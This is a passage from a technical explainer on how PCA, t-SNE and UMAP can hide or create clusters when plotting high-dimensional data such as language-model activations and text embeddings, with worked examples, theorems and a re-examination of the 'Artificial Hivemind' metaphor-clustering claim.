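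One simple precaution is to look at later components. De Bodt and colleagues note that analysts often plot them in pairs for this reason. In the example, any plot that included the sixth component would show the two clusters. But a researcher who plotted every pair of the first five components would see a blob in all ten plots.

### The visible groups are a minimum

Every gap on a linear plot is also a gap in the full space, but groups that are separate in the full space can overlap on the plot. The number of separate groups on the plot is therefore a lower bound on the number in the full space.

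For example, eight clusters of equal size might sit at the corners of a box with sides 12, 11 and 10, with unit variance around each corner. The first two principal components follow the two longest sides, so the plot shows four groups, each made of two overlapping clusters. Four is a correct lower bound on the number of clusters, but only half the true number.

PCA shows clusters less clearly as their number grows. If $K$ equal clusters have means that are all $\Delta$ apart, the means span $K-1$ directions and add only $\Delta^2/(2K)$ to the variance in each. Small clusters are also hard to see. A group that makes up a share $p$ of the data, with its mean $\Delta$ from the mean of the rest, adds $p(1-p)\Delta^2$ to the variance. The table shows both quantities when the means are 10 apart and the variance within each cluster is 1.

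| Arrangement | Directions involved | Variance added in each |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal clusters | 1 | 25 |
| Ten equal clusters | 9 | 5 |
| A hundred equal clusters | 99 | 0.5 |
| One cluster with 1% of the points, and the rest | 1 | 0.99 |

With a hundred clusters, a plot looks like one blob even without nuisance directions, because the cluster centres are less spread out along each axis than the points within each cluster. No pair of directions is better than the rest, and any pair can capture only about 2% of the variance between clusters. This matters for language models, whose activations may well reflect many topics or contexts rather than one big division.

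### Most projections look like a bell curve

A shapeless plot is also the normal result of projecting high-dimensional data, whether or not the data have structure. Diaconis and Freedman proved the basic theorem in 1984, and *Quantitative Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* (Meckes, 2008) restates it for a fixed list of points $x_1,\dots,x_n$ in $d$ dimensions. Like Dümbgen and Zerial's version, this one requires the points to be nearly at right angles to one another, but it also requires them to have about the same length. Formally, for some $\sigma^2>0$ and every $\epsilon>0$, the share of points with $\big|\,\|x_j\|^2-\sigma^2 d\,\big|>\epsilon d$ and the share of pairs with $|x_j^{\top}x_k|>\epsilon d$ must go to zero as $n$ and $d$ grow.

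If they do, the distribution of the projected points approaches a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$ for all but a vanishing share of directions. The theorem doesn't require the points to come from a bell curve in the full space, or even from a continuous distribution.

The example with the sixth component roughly meets these conditions. Squared lengths vary by about 7% around their average, and the cosine between two points is typically about 0.05. Along a random direction, the two cluster means are typically $10/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.16, apart, while the standard deviation within each cluster is about 1. A second peak starts to form when the means are two standard deviations apart, and fewer than one random direction in $10^{36}$ would separate them that much.

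Dümbgen and Zerial state the conditions in terms of means and variances, for data whose coordinates, after a suitable rotation, are independent and have distributions that differ only in mean and variance. The squared length of the mean must be small compared with $d$, the average variance must converge as $d$ grows, and no single direction may have a variance comparable to $d$. They conclude that several normal-looking projections are no reason to believe that the data as a whole are normal.

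*A Concentration Theorem for Projections* (Dasgupta, Hsu and Verma, 2012) gives an example using a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle. Its corners are all equally far apart, so every corner is about as isolated as a point can be. The paper shows the 1,001 corners of a 1,000-dimensional simplex projected onto a random plane, next to a plot of 1,001 draws from a two-dimensional bell curve, and the two plots look alike.

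Their theorem covers projections to more than one dimension. For most projections from $D$ to $k$ dimensions, the share of points inside any disc on the plot (or ball, in more dimensions) is close to the share that a mixture of round bell curves would put there. The difference is at most of the order of $(e\,k^2/D)^{1/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $e$ measures how much more the data vary in some directions than in others. A mixture is needed because the points may lie at different distances from the origin. It has heavier tails than a single bell curve but still only one peak.

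Meckes gives explicit bounds for one-dimensional projections with $n$ and $d$ fixed. Let $B$ be the largest mean squared projection in any direction, which for centred data is the first eigenvalue in PCA. For a smooth summary of the projected points (a bounded function that can't change quickly), the chance that its average differs from the bell-curve value by more than $\epsilon$ is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(d-1)\,\epsilon^2}{32\,B}\right),$$

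provided $\epsilon$ is above a minimum that depends on $B$, $d$ and how much the lengths vary. Typical departures are therefore of the order of $\sqrt{B/d}$ or less. A companion result implies that the average number of random directions someone must try before finding one that is clearly not Gaussian grows exponentially with $d$.

These guarantees are weak at the size of real activations, though. In the worked example, $B$ is 100 and the formula applies only to departures above 0.98, so it is close to useless for a summary whose values lie between −1 and 1. The direct calculation of 0.16 is far more informative. The theorems explain why blobs are common, but they don't predict how round a particular plot should be.

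They also do not apply to every dataset with clusters. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that if two clusters are far enough apart, $e$ becomes so large that the bound is uninformative, and a typical projection then keeps the clusters apart. The distance required is very large in high dimensions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions with unit noise, two centres would have to be about 180 standard deviations apart for a random plane to show them about four standard deviations apart.

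PCA usually shows clusters better than a random projection does, because it selects directions of high variance and large clusters add variance. When Dasgupta and colleagues projected images of the handwritten digit 1, news articles about Canada and recordings of the sound "s", the random projections mostly looked like mixtures of spherical Gaussians, while the first principal components showed other shapes. A single blob on a PCA plot is therefore somewhat more informative than one on a random projection, but only about structure that adds a lot of variance.

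### How many samples PCA needs

Even with no nuisance directions, PCA can miss clusters because the sample is too small. For pure noise with variance 1 in every direction, the first component has a standard deviation of about $1+\sqrt{d/n}$, so with 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions its variance is about 9.1. A real split has to stand out from this noise to be visible in the projection.

Let $\theta=\Delta^2/4$ be the variance that two equal clusters add. Random matrix theory gives the sample variance of the component that picks up the split as approximately

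$$(1+\theta)\left(1+\frac{d}{n\,\theta}\right),\qquad\text{provided}\quad \theta=\frac{\Delta^2}{4}>\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} .$$

At $\theta=\sqrt{d/n}$ the formula gives $(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2$, the top of the range for noise. Below that threshold, no component stands out, and in large samples the first component is nearly at right angles to the direction that separates the clusters. Mathematicians call this sudden change the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition. The model behind it is the spiked covariance model, which has a few strong directions in otherwise uniform noise.

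For $d=4096$ and $n=1000$, the clusters must be at least 2.85 standard deviations apart. The threshold falls slowly as the sample grows:

| Number of activations | Smallest detectable distance between two equal clusters |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.85 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.9 |

PCA on 1,000 activations would not reveal two clusters 2.8 standard deviations apart, even though they have two density peaks along the direction that separates them. A threshold halfway between the clusters along that direction classifies about 92% of points correctly.

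The clusters may not be obvious even above the threshold. With 1,000 activations and clusters four standard deviations apart, the first component mixes the true direction with noise, and the groups appear only about 2.4 standard deviations apart along it. On the plot, the density halfway between them is about 90% of the peak density, compared with 27% in the full space, and few people would notice such a shallow dip among 1,000 dots.

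The split in the worked example adds 25 to the variance, well above the threshold of 2.02. With 1,000 prompts, its component would have a sample variance of about 30, far above the noise. But if only 10 of the 1,000 prompts form a cluster, with a mean 10 standard deviations from that of the rest, they add just 0.99. This is below the threshold, so no component separates them from the rest, however many the researcher plots. A hundred equal clusters, with means all 10 standard deviations apart, would need more than 16,000 activations to show up.

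### When a few tokens take over the plot

"Massive activations" are a further problem in transformers, the networks behind most language models. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes them as extreme values that a small number of tokens have in a few coordinates. They often occur on the first token of the input. In an ungated baseline model in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), the largest coordinate reached 17,536, on the first token at layer 8, compared with 378 in a version with gated attention.

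Such a token can determine the first principal component almost by itself. Suppose a researcher plots all the tokens of a text, and one of them is at a distance $L$ from the mean of the others. If the others have a mean squared distance $v$ from their own mean and there are $T$ tokens in all, the share of the total variance that comes from the outlier is

$$\frac{L^2}{L^2+T\,v}.$$

With 512 tokens and an outlier 100 times as far out as a typical token ($L=100\sqrt v$), the share of variance explained is 95%. At 1,000 times, it is 99.95%. The plot would show one distant dot and everything else packed into a small area. High explained variance therefore doesn't guarantee that the plot shows the clusters.

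Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, measured this effect in six models as they read maths problems. In the middle layers, the first token's vector grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and the token vectors nearly lay along a single line. They also proved that the largest squared singular value of the table of token vectors is at least the squared length of the first token's vector. This bound applies before the mean is subtracted, so it doesn't describe PCA exactly, but the formula above gives much the same answer after subtraction.

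They then tested whether the large first token was the cause. In LLaMA3 8B, they removed one part of the first layer's contribution to that token, and its length stayed at no more than twice that of the other tokens. A measure of how evenly the vectors spread across directions, which is zero when they all lie along one line, stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. The other tokens were evidently spread across directions too, but the first token's much greater length had hidden this.

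Combining tokens from many prompts makes the effect easy to misread. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that after a certain layer, the first token's vector points in almost the same direction whatever the input. A plot of all tokens from 1,000 prompts could then show the 1,000 first tokens in one tight spot and all the others in another. The gap is real, but it separates tokens by their position in the text, and any division by meaning would be hidden within the second spot.

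Plots with one late token per prompt mostly avoid this problem because they leave out the first tokens. A single coordinate can still dominate them if it varies a lot between prompts. One coordinate with a standard deviation of 100 among 4,095 others with a standard deviation of 1 accounts for 71% of the variance. Two such coordinates would take up both axes. A large value that is the same for every prompt has no effect, because PCA subtracts the mean.

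### The Wikipedia paragraphs

Sample size can't explain why PCA showed only a blur for the Simple English Wikipedia data, where t-SNE and UMAP showed islands of topics. With 485,900 paragraphs in 768 dimensions and uniform noise, two equal clusters only 0.4 standard deviations apart would be above the threshold.

A better explanation is that the structure consists of many small topics, with no single large division. De Bodt and colleagues measured what share of each paragraph's ten nearest neighbours in the full space were still among its ten nearest on the plot. To two decimal places, the share was 0.26 for t-SNE, 0.08 for UMAP and 0.00 for PCA. Two paragraphs about the same video game might be neighbours in the full space, but on the PCA plot thousands of unrelated paragraphs lie between them. So we can't tell from the blur whether such small groups exist.

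The topic colours on the published plots come from running a clustering algorithm on the UMAP plot itself, and a language model then named each cluster. The colours therefore had to match UMAP's islands, and de Bodt and colleagues say they serve only as annotation. The fact that the names make sense is stronger evidence than the matching colours, because neither UMAP nor the clustering algorithm saw the text. But the language model that produced the vectors read each paragraph with its article's title in front, so paragraphs from one article may be close partly because they share a title.

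PCA also kept overall distances slightly better than the neighbour embeddings did. The correlation between distances on the plot and in the full space was 0.32 for PCA, 0.27 for t-SNE and 0.23 for UMAP. None of these is high, and PCA's small advantage doesn't help someone looking for topics.

### Metaphors about time

People who see clusters in a PCA plot can also conclude, without enough evidence, that there are no others. This inference is part of a recent dispute about how similar language models' writing is. The vectors in that dispute come from a separate embedding model applied to the finished answers, not from inside the models that wrote them, but the geometry is the same.

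In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and plotted the first two principal components of the embedded answers. They described "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection", a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". They took this as an example of a wider pattern of different models converging on the same ideas.

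Their case for that pattern depends on cosine similarities between answers to 100 open-ended prompts, measured in the embedding space rather than on the plot. For 79% of the combinations of model and prompt, the model's answers to that prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, average similarities ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and some answers shared whole phrases.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined the example. They quote the original description as "just two primary clusters". This is a stronger claim than a remark about regions on a plot, because "just two" means that no others exist. They collected 9,000 new answers from 15 models on 12 topics, including time, and embedded them with the model Jiang and colleagues used and with a second one. The first two components explained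 25–41% of the variance, depending on the topic and the embedding, and it took 60–110 components to reach 90%.

Low explained variance doesn't by itself rule out two clusters. If two clusters are 10 standard deviations apart in 4,096 dimensions of unit noise, with no nuisance directions, the first component explains only 0.6% of the variance. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that a gradual decline in variance from one component to the next is common in sentence embeddings and rules out only tight clusters that would concentrate the variance.

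Schaeffer and colleagues therefore also counted clusters without relying on the plot, mostly using 128-dimensional versions of the embeddings. One method fits a mixture of round clusters on a sphere and penalises extra ones. HDBSCAN looks for dense regions. The eigengap method links each point to its nearest neighbours and looks for a gap between the eigenvalues of the resulting network. They ran all three on their own data and on 2,150 answers about time from 43 models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared with them.

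| Method | New answers, range over 12 topics | Shared answers, all 2,150 | Shared answers, samples of 750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture on a sphere | 22–41 | 42 | 16–18 |
| HDBSCAN | 6–17 | 5 | 2–3 |
| Eigengap | 4–23 | 4 | 1–3 |

On the new answers, all three methods found more than two clusters for every topic. In samples of 750 shared answers, the same size as the new data for each topic, two of the methods found between one and three clusters, which Schaeffer and colleagues attribute to neighbouring clusters merging in a coarser geometry. The mixture method never found close to two clusters, but they caution that it can split clusters too finely in high dimensions. The number of clusters found depends heavily on the method, so these counts are weak evidence for any particular number.

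The text of the answers gives a more direct test. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model, Claude Fable 5, record what each answer compared time to. In the 750 new answers about time, 80.5% used a river and 13.6% a weaver, and some answers used more than one comparison. In the shared answers, 90.2% used a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving. One metaphor dominated and many others were rare, which is consistent with a PCA plot that hides small groups. But the shared answers came from a different set of models than the 25 in the original plot, so they can't show exactly what was in that plot's smaller region.

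Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the answers concentrate on rivers, which accounted for 85.1% of the 617 new answers that committed to a single metaphor. They also accept that some of the wider similarity remains under a stricter comparison. Pairs of answers to the same prompt exceeded a similarity of 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas. The evidence therefore supports the claim that these models overwhelmingly use the same metaphor, but not that their answers form only two clusters.

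### What a PCA plot without clusters rules out

A single blob shows that no weighted sum of the two plotted components separates the data into groups with a gap between them, since each weighted sum corresponds to a direction in the plot. PCA puts the directions of largest variance first, so the data vary no more along the unplotted components than along the plotted ones, which limits how far apart any hidden groups can be.

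Suppose two groups, with shares $p$ and $1-p$ of the points, have means $g$ apart on the plot and $\Delta$ apart in the full space. The part of the difference that the plot hides is at right angles to the first two components. No direction at right angles to them has a variance above $\lambda_3$, the variance of the third component, and the hidden part of the split can't add more than that. This gives

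$$\Delta^2\le g^2+\frac{\lambda_3}{p(1-p)} .$$

If two groups of equal size have the same mean on the plot, $\Delta$ is at most $2\sqrt{\lambda_3}$. In the worked example, $\lambda_3=100$, so a researcher who saw only the blob could conclude that the means of the two kinds of prompt were at most 20 apart; the true distance was 10. The bound holds exactly for the activations in the sample, whatever the shape of the groups, and requires only $\lambda_3$, which any PCA program reports.

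The Wikipedia plot is shapeless, but it still limits how far apart large groups of paragraphs could be in the full space. The first two components hold 6.6% of the variance, so the third can hold at most 3.3%. If two equal halves of the paragraphs had the same mean on the plot, their means in the full space could differ by at most about a quarter of the typical distance between two paragraphs. For a topic with 1% of the paragraphs, the same formula gives a limit of 1.3 times the typical distance, which is hardly a restriction. Wikipedia could therefore contain a hundred well-separated topics of that size without the PCA plot showing any of them.

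## How t-SNE and UMAP place points

PCA can hide a hundred topics because every pair of points counts towards the variance, and almost all pairs in a large dataset are unrelated. t-SNE and UMAP instead work mainly from each point's nearest neighbours. Both first use the activations to compute how strongly each pair of points is linked. They then place the points on the page and move them in small steps, pulling linked points together and pushing others apart until the layout settles.

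### How t-SNE measures who is near whom

In t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, each point $x_i$ has its own bell curve, centred on it. The height of the curve at every other point, divided by the total, gives the affinity

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp\!\big(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)} .$$

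For each $i$, these affinities sum to 1, so we can treat them as the probabilities of picking each other point as a neighbour of $x_i$.

The width $\sigma_i$ differs from point to point. The user chooses one number for the whole dataset, the perplexity, and the program searches for the $\sigma_i$ that gives

$$2^{H_i}=\text{perplexity},\qquad H_i=-\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i} .$$

If $k$ neighbours shared the affinity equally, the perplexity would be $k$, so perplexity acts as a smooth count of neighbours. Typical values are 5 to 50. The curves are narrower where points are denser.

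The affinity of $x_j$ as seen from $x_i$ usually differs from the affinity of $x_i$ as seen from $x_j$, so t-SNE averages the two and rescales them to add up to 1 over the whole table:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2n} .$$

Van der Maaten and Hinton chose this average because, with a single width for all points, an outlier would have almost no affinity to any other point, and its position on the plot would hardly affect the result.

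To see how this affects distances, suppose four points lie on a line, with A at 0, B at 1, C at 3 and D at 10. The perplexity is 1.5, which is low because each point has only three possible neighbors.

| Point | Width $\sigma_i$ | Affinity to A | to B | to C | to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.49 | – | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.91 | 0.86 | – | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| C | 1.17 | 0.14 | 0.86 | – | 0.00 |
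| D | 2.64 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.89 | – |

Each point's nearest neighbour gets a conditional probability of 0.86 to 0.89, whether it is 1, 2 or 7 away. After averaging, $p_{ij}$ is 0.215 for A and B, 0.125 for B and C, 0.111 for C and D, and 0.035 for A and C. C and D are 7 apart and A and C only 3, but C and D have about three times the affinity because C is D's nearest neighbour, while A and C are only each other's second-nearest. Moving D out to 100 would leave its affinity with C at 0.11.

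### How t-SNE arranges the plot

On the plot, t-SNE measures affinity with a different curve:

$$q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\ne l}(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2)^{-1}} ,$$

where $y_i$ is the plotted position of $x_i$. This curve has much heavier tails than a bell curve. Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced it to deal with what they call the crowding problem. In ten dimensions, the shell between distances $r$ and $2r$ from a point has 1,023 times the volume of the ball inside it. On a page, the corresponding ring has only three times the area of the disc. A plot with the right small distances therefore has far too little room for points at moderate distances. In SNE, an older method with bell curves on the plot too, many weak attractions from such points crushed everything towards the centre and prevented gaps between natural clusters.

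t-SNE's heavy-tailed curve lets it place moderately distant points much farther apart. Two plotted points must be about 10 units apart for their affinity to fall to a hundredth of that of two points in the same spot, compared with 2.1 units under SNE's bell curve. Some of the white space on a t-SNE plot therefore comes from the choice of curve.

The program looks for positions that make the $q_{ij}$ match the $p_{ij}$, by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence

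$$L=\sum_{i\ne j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}} .$$

It does this by gradient descent, which moves each $y_i$ a little at a time in the direction

$$4\sum_j (p_{ij}-q_{ij})\,\frac{y_j-y_i}{1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2} .$$

If $p_{ij}$ is larger than $q_{ij}$, the two points attract each other, and if it is smaller they repel.

The four points on the line show that t-SNE's objective is not to reproduce distances, even when a plot could easily do so. Plotting the points at their original positions, 0, 1, 3 and 10, gives a loss of 0.34. Plotting them at 0, 2, 4.8 and 7.9 cuts the loss to about 0.04, although it changes the distances between successive points from 1, 2 and 7 to 2, 2.8 and 3.1.

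Van der Maaten and Hinton started with the points in a tiny random blob and ran 1,000 steps. For the first 50, they multiplied every $p_{ij}$ by 4, which they called early exaggeration. The $q_{ij}$ still add up to 1, so nearly all of them are too small to match, and attraction dominates. The natural clusters contract into tight clumps with empty space between them, which lets them move past one another before the normal forces resume. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) report in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that Cai and Ma have since proved this phase asymptotically equivalent to spectral clustering, which groups points using the eigenvectors of a neighbour graph.

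The loss has many local minima, and the starting positions can affect which one the program reaches and how the groups are arranged. The original experiments first reduced every dataset to 30 dimensions with PCA, so a split that fell outside those 30 components couldn't appear in the t-SNE plot.

### What the t-SNE loss hardly penalises

Substituting the formula for $q_{ij}$ into the loss separates the attraction from the repulsion:

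$$L=\text{constant}+\sum_{i\ne j}p_{ij}\log\!\big(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2\big)+\log\sum_{i\ne j}\frac{1}{1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2} .$$

The middle term keeps neighbours together. A pair with almost no affinity appears only in the last term, where it is one of a huge number of pairs and contributes very little once the two points are some way apart. The repulsion between them falls roughly as the cube of their distance, so doubling the distance cuts it to about an eighth.

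Suppose 1,000 points each have 30 equally strong neighbours, nearly all of them about 1 away on the plot. Moving one pair of neighbours from 10 to 20 apart would raise t-SNE's loss by at least 90 times as much as the same move would lower it for an unrelated pair. The loss therefore strongly penalises separating neighbours and also penalises overlap between unrelated points, but it barely depends on whether two unrelated points are 10 or 20 apart.

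### How UMAP builds its graph

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, derived their method from topology and category theory, but the program itself builds a weighted graph and then draws it. For each point it finds the $k$ nearest neighbours, where $k$ is the setting n_neighbors, 15 by default. It then subtracts the distance to the nearest one, $\rho_i$, from all $k$ distances and converts the results into weights:

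$$w_{i\to j}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\max(0,\,d(x_i,x_j)-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right),\qquad \sum_{j}w_{i\to j}=\log_2 k .$$

The second equation fixes $\sigma_i$, much as the perplexity does in t-SNE. McInnes and colleagues chose $\log_2 k$ by experiment. The rescaling is based on the assumption that the data are spread evenly over some curved surface, so if points look sparse in one region, the surface must be stretched there. Real data seldom fit this assumption, and the rescaling removes most of the information about density from the graph.

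Topos Institute's *Understanding UMAP* (2024), a plain-language guide to the method, suggests reading each weight as the probability that a link exists. If two points each have a link to the other, with probabilities $w_{i\to j}$ and $w_{j\to i}$, the chance that at least one of the links exists is

$$\mu_{ij}=w_{i\to j}+w_{j\to i}-w_{i\to j}\,w_{j\to i} ,$$

which is the formula UMAP uses for the final weight. Pairs that are not neighbours in either direction get zero.

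For the four points on the line, with $k=3$, the weights are:

| Pair | Distance | Weight in each direction | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| B and C | 2 | 0.57 and 1 | 1 |
| C and D | 7 | 0.05 and 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 3 | 0.53 and 0.54 | 0.78 |
| B and D | 9 | 0.01 and 0.36 | 0.37 |
| A and D | 10 | 0.06 and 0.22 | 0.26 |

In UMAP, a point's link to its nearest neighbour always has weight 1, however far away that neighbour is. UMAP therefore keeps less information about distance than t-SNE, which gave A and B a higher affinity than C and D.

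### How UMAP draws the graph

On the plot, UMAP measures similarity with another heavy-tailed curve, $\nu_{ij}=1/(1+a\|y_i-y_j\|^{2b})$. The setting min_dist, which controls how tightly points can pack, determines $a$ and $b$. The published aim is to make each $\nu_{ij}$ match $\mu_{ij}$ by minimising the cross-entropy

$$-\sum_{i<j}\Big[\mu_{ij}\log\nu_{ij}+(1-\mu_{ij})\log(1-\nu_{ij})\Big] .$$

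The first part pulls linked points together, and the second pushes unlinked ones apart.

Computing the second part for every pair would take too long, so UMAP samples pairs instead. It usually starts from a spectral layout, which uses eigenvectors of the graph, and then makes repeated passes over the edges. In each pass, it picks each edge with a probability equal to its weight and pulls the two endpoints together. It then draws a few points at random from the whole dataset, five by default, and pushes one endpoint away from each of them. This method, called negative sampling, makes UMAP fast but also changes what it minimises.

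### The loss UMAP in effect minimises

Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, worked out the average effect of this sampling. Let $d_i$ be the sum of the weights on all of point $i$'s edges, which is usually close to $\log_2 k$, or 3.9 at the default setting. In one pass, the program picks about $d_i$ edges starting from $i$ and draws $m$ random points for each. Any particular point $j$ therefore repels $i$ only about $d_i m/n$ times per pass. Averaged over both directions, the repulsion between $i$ and $j$ has weight

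$$\frac{(d_i+d_j)\,m}{2n}\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad 1-\mu_{ij} .$$

With 10,000 points and the default settings, the effective weight is about 0.002, while the intended weight in the published loss is 1 for almost every pair. In gene-activity data from cells of the worm *C. elegans*, the intended weight averaged 0.9999 and the largest effective weight was 0.0043.

Such weak repulsion changes the similarity that each pair moves towards. For a single pair, the effective loss is lowest at

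$$\nu^{*}_{ij}=\frac{\mu_{ij}}{\mu_{ij}+\dfrac{(d_i+d_j)\,m}{2n}} .$$

With 10,000 points, a weight of 1 gives a target of 0.998, a weight of 0.1 gives 0.98, and a weight of 0 gives 0. Differences between nonzero weights therefore hardly matter, and UMAP in effect draws a graph in which any two points are either neighbours or not.

Damrich and Hamprecht tested this on the worm data by reversing the weights, so that the farthest of a cell's neighbours had the strongest link. The plot looked much the same, if anything slightly better. They also ran UMAP on 1,000 points spread evenly over a flat ring, which needs no reduction, and started it from the correct layout. The ring contracted almost to a thin circle. UMAP's published loss was higher for this result (70,235) than for a layout with all points infinitely far apart (62,959), so the program can't have been minimising that loss.

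The effective loss is an approximation because the sampled updates do not correspond exactly to any loss unless each randomly drawn point moves too. Damrich and Hamprecht found that moving these points makes little visible difference. The order of the updates also matters. *ibUMAP* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared UMAP, which moves points immediately after each sampled interaction, with a version that computes all the forces before moving any points. With the same graph and starting positions, the second version had lower trustworthiness on all 59 datasets tested, meaning that fewer of the neighbours on the plot were true neighbours.

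### Why UMAP's groups are tighter

Under UMAP's effective loss, the target similarity for neighbours is almost 1, and two points reach a similarity of 1 only when they coincide. Neighbours therefore attract each other until repulsion from all other points balances the attraction. In t-SNE, two neighbours start to repel each other once their similarity in the projection, $q_{ij}$, exceeds their similarity in the original space, $p_{ij}$, which leaves more space between points within a group.

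Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020), in *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, varied the balance between attraction and repulsion by leaving t-SNE's exaggeration on at different strengths. UMAP plots resembled t-SNE plots with extra attraction. Plots from ForceAtlas2, a method for drawing networks, resembled t-SNE plots with even more attraction, and Laplacian Eigenmaps, a spectral method, corresponded to the strongest attraction.

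They also found that stronger attraction represents continuous structure better, while stronger repulsion represents separate clusters better and keeps more of the true nearest neighbours. Stronger attraction can still produce tight groups like UMAP's, because it acts along every chain of neighbours. It shrinks a compact group into a small dense island, and it narrows a continuous band while holding it together, as happened to the ring. The results for the Wikipedia paragraphs fit the finding about repulsion, since t-SNE kept far more of their nearest neighbours than UMAP did.

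For 10,000 points, UMAP's published loss has a total repulsive weight about 2,500 times the total attractive weight, because unlinked pairs far outnumber linked ones. Negative sampling cuts the ratio to about five to one, whatever the size of the dataset. Damrich and Hamprecht conjecture that this balance between attraction and repulsion, rather than the topological theory, explains UMAP's success.

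### The connection to classical methods

Draganov and Dohn (2024), in *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction*, proved that PCA can also place points by attraction and repulsion. Starting from random positions, a program can pull and push pairs of points until their inner products on the plot match those in the full space as closely as possible. The result is the PCA plot, up to rotation or reflection. The same procedure with different inputs produces classical multidimensional scaling and Isomap, which uses distances along a neighbour graph. Unlike in t-SNE and UMAP, the forces in PCA depend on the actual geometry of every pair, including pairs that are far apart.

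Draganov and Dohn reproduced UMAP's plots with a modified form of locally linear embedding. This classical method describes each point as a weighted average of its neighbours and looks for a layout in which the same averages hold. They added a nonlinear similarity curve to both the input and the plot, and used ordinary gradient descent without UMAP's sampling. The resulting plots looked the same as UMAP's, and classifying points by their neighbours was similarly accurate in both. They conjecture that, with high probability, UMAP comes within a constant factor of the best value of the modified method's objective, but they have not proved it. They could not recreate t-SNE in the same way.

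If the conjecture is right, two points that are close on a UMAP plot should have neighbourhoods that overlap heavily in the full space. We could still infer little about points that are far apart on the plot, because UMAP's repulsion fades almost as quickly as t-SNE's. It falls to about a seventh when the distance doubles, so beyond a certain distance the algorithm again does little to favour one separation over another.

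### Why two dimensions are not enough even for neighbours

Keeping neighbours close and everything else farther away is a much weaker goal than preserving all distances. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) proved that, with enough points, a plot usually can't achieve even the weaker goal.

The starting point is a neighbour graph, which records only whether each pair of points are neighbours. A layout preserves the graph if there is some threshold $r$ such that all neighbours are less than $r$ apart and all non-neighbours are at least $\alpha r$ apart. With $\alpha=1$, joining every pair closer than $r$ recovers the graph exactly. With $\alpha=0.5$, some non-neighbours may be closer together than some neighbours, but they must still be at least $r/2$ apart. The definition places no other limit on distances between non-neighbours.

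For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 2, and at least 82 points, all but a share $2^{-n/5}$ of the possible graphs on $n$ points need a space of dimension at least

$$\frac{\log n-2\log 2}{2\log(8/\alpha)} .$$

The theorem covers curved spaces as well as flat ones, so it uses the doubling dimension, the smallest whole number $d$ for which $2^d$ balls of half the radius can cover any ball. A flat page has doubling dimension 3. A dimension of $\log_2 n$, rounded up, is always enough, so the required dimension grows with $\log n$ and no faster.

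The obstacle is easiest to see in a star, a graph in which one central point is a neighbour of all the others and no two of the others are neighbours. In two dimensions, with $\alpha=1$, a star can have at most five outer points. If there were six within $r$ of the centre, two of them would be at most 60 degrees apart as seen from the centre, and so within $r$ of each other. With $\alpha=0.5$ the limit is higher, but still below 25. In thousands of dimensions, a star can have thousands of outer points, because they can all lie at right angles to one another as seen from the centre. If each is at a distance $L$ from the centre, they are $1.41L$ apart, so each is closer to the centre than to any other outer point.

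The theorem's bound is small even for large datasets. With $\alpha=1$, it exceeds 3 only beyond about a million points. Also, in most possible graphs each point is a neighbour of about half the others, which makes them very unlike a graph with 15 neighbours per point. Snoeck and colleagues prove a similar result for graphs in which every point has the same small number of neighbours, where the bound grows at least as fast as $\log n/\log\log n$. With 16 neighbours each, that bound exceeds 3 only at around 20 million points. For exact recovery in ordinary Euclidean space, almost all graphs need a dimension of at least $n/15-1/4$, which rules out a two-dimensional plot for just 60 points, but this result doesn't extend to graphs with few neighbours per point.

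Clusters only partly help. Snoeck and colleagues considered graphs with $K$ planted groups, in which two points are neighbours with probability $p$ if they share a group and $q$ if they don't. For groups of about equal size, the required dimension is, with high probability, at least

$$\frac{(1-\xi)\log n+\xi\log(K/2)}{\log(8/\alpha)},\qquad \xi=p-q+pq .$$

With $p=0.9$ and $q=0.1$, the groups are obvious, but $\xi$ is 0.89 and the bound still grows with $\log n$, about a ninth as fast as with $\xi=0$. If every point is a neighbour of all the others in its group, $\xi$ is 1, and for $\alpha\le 1$ the bound depends only on the number of groups, because a layout can put each group in one spot. For $\alpha>1$, the bound grows with $\log n$ even when $\xi$ is 1. Complete groups with no links between them are easy to lay out, even on a line.

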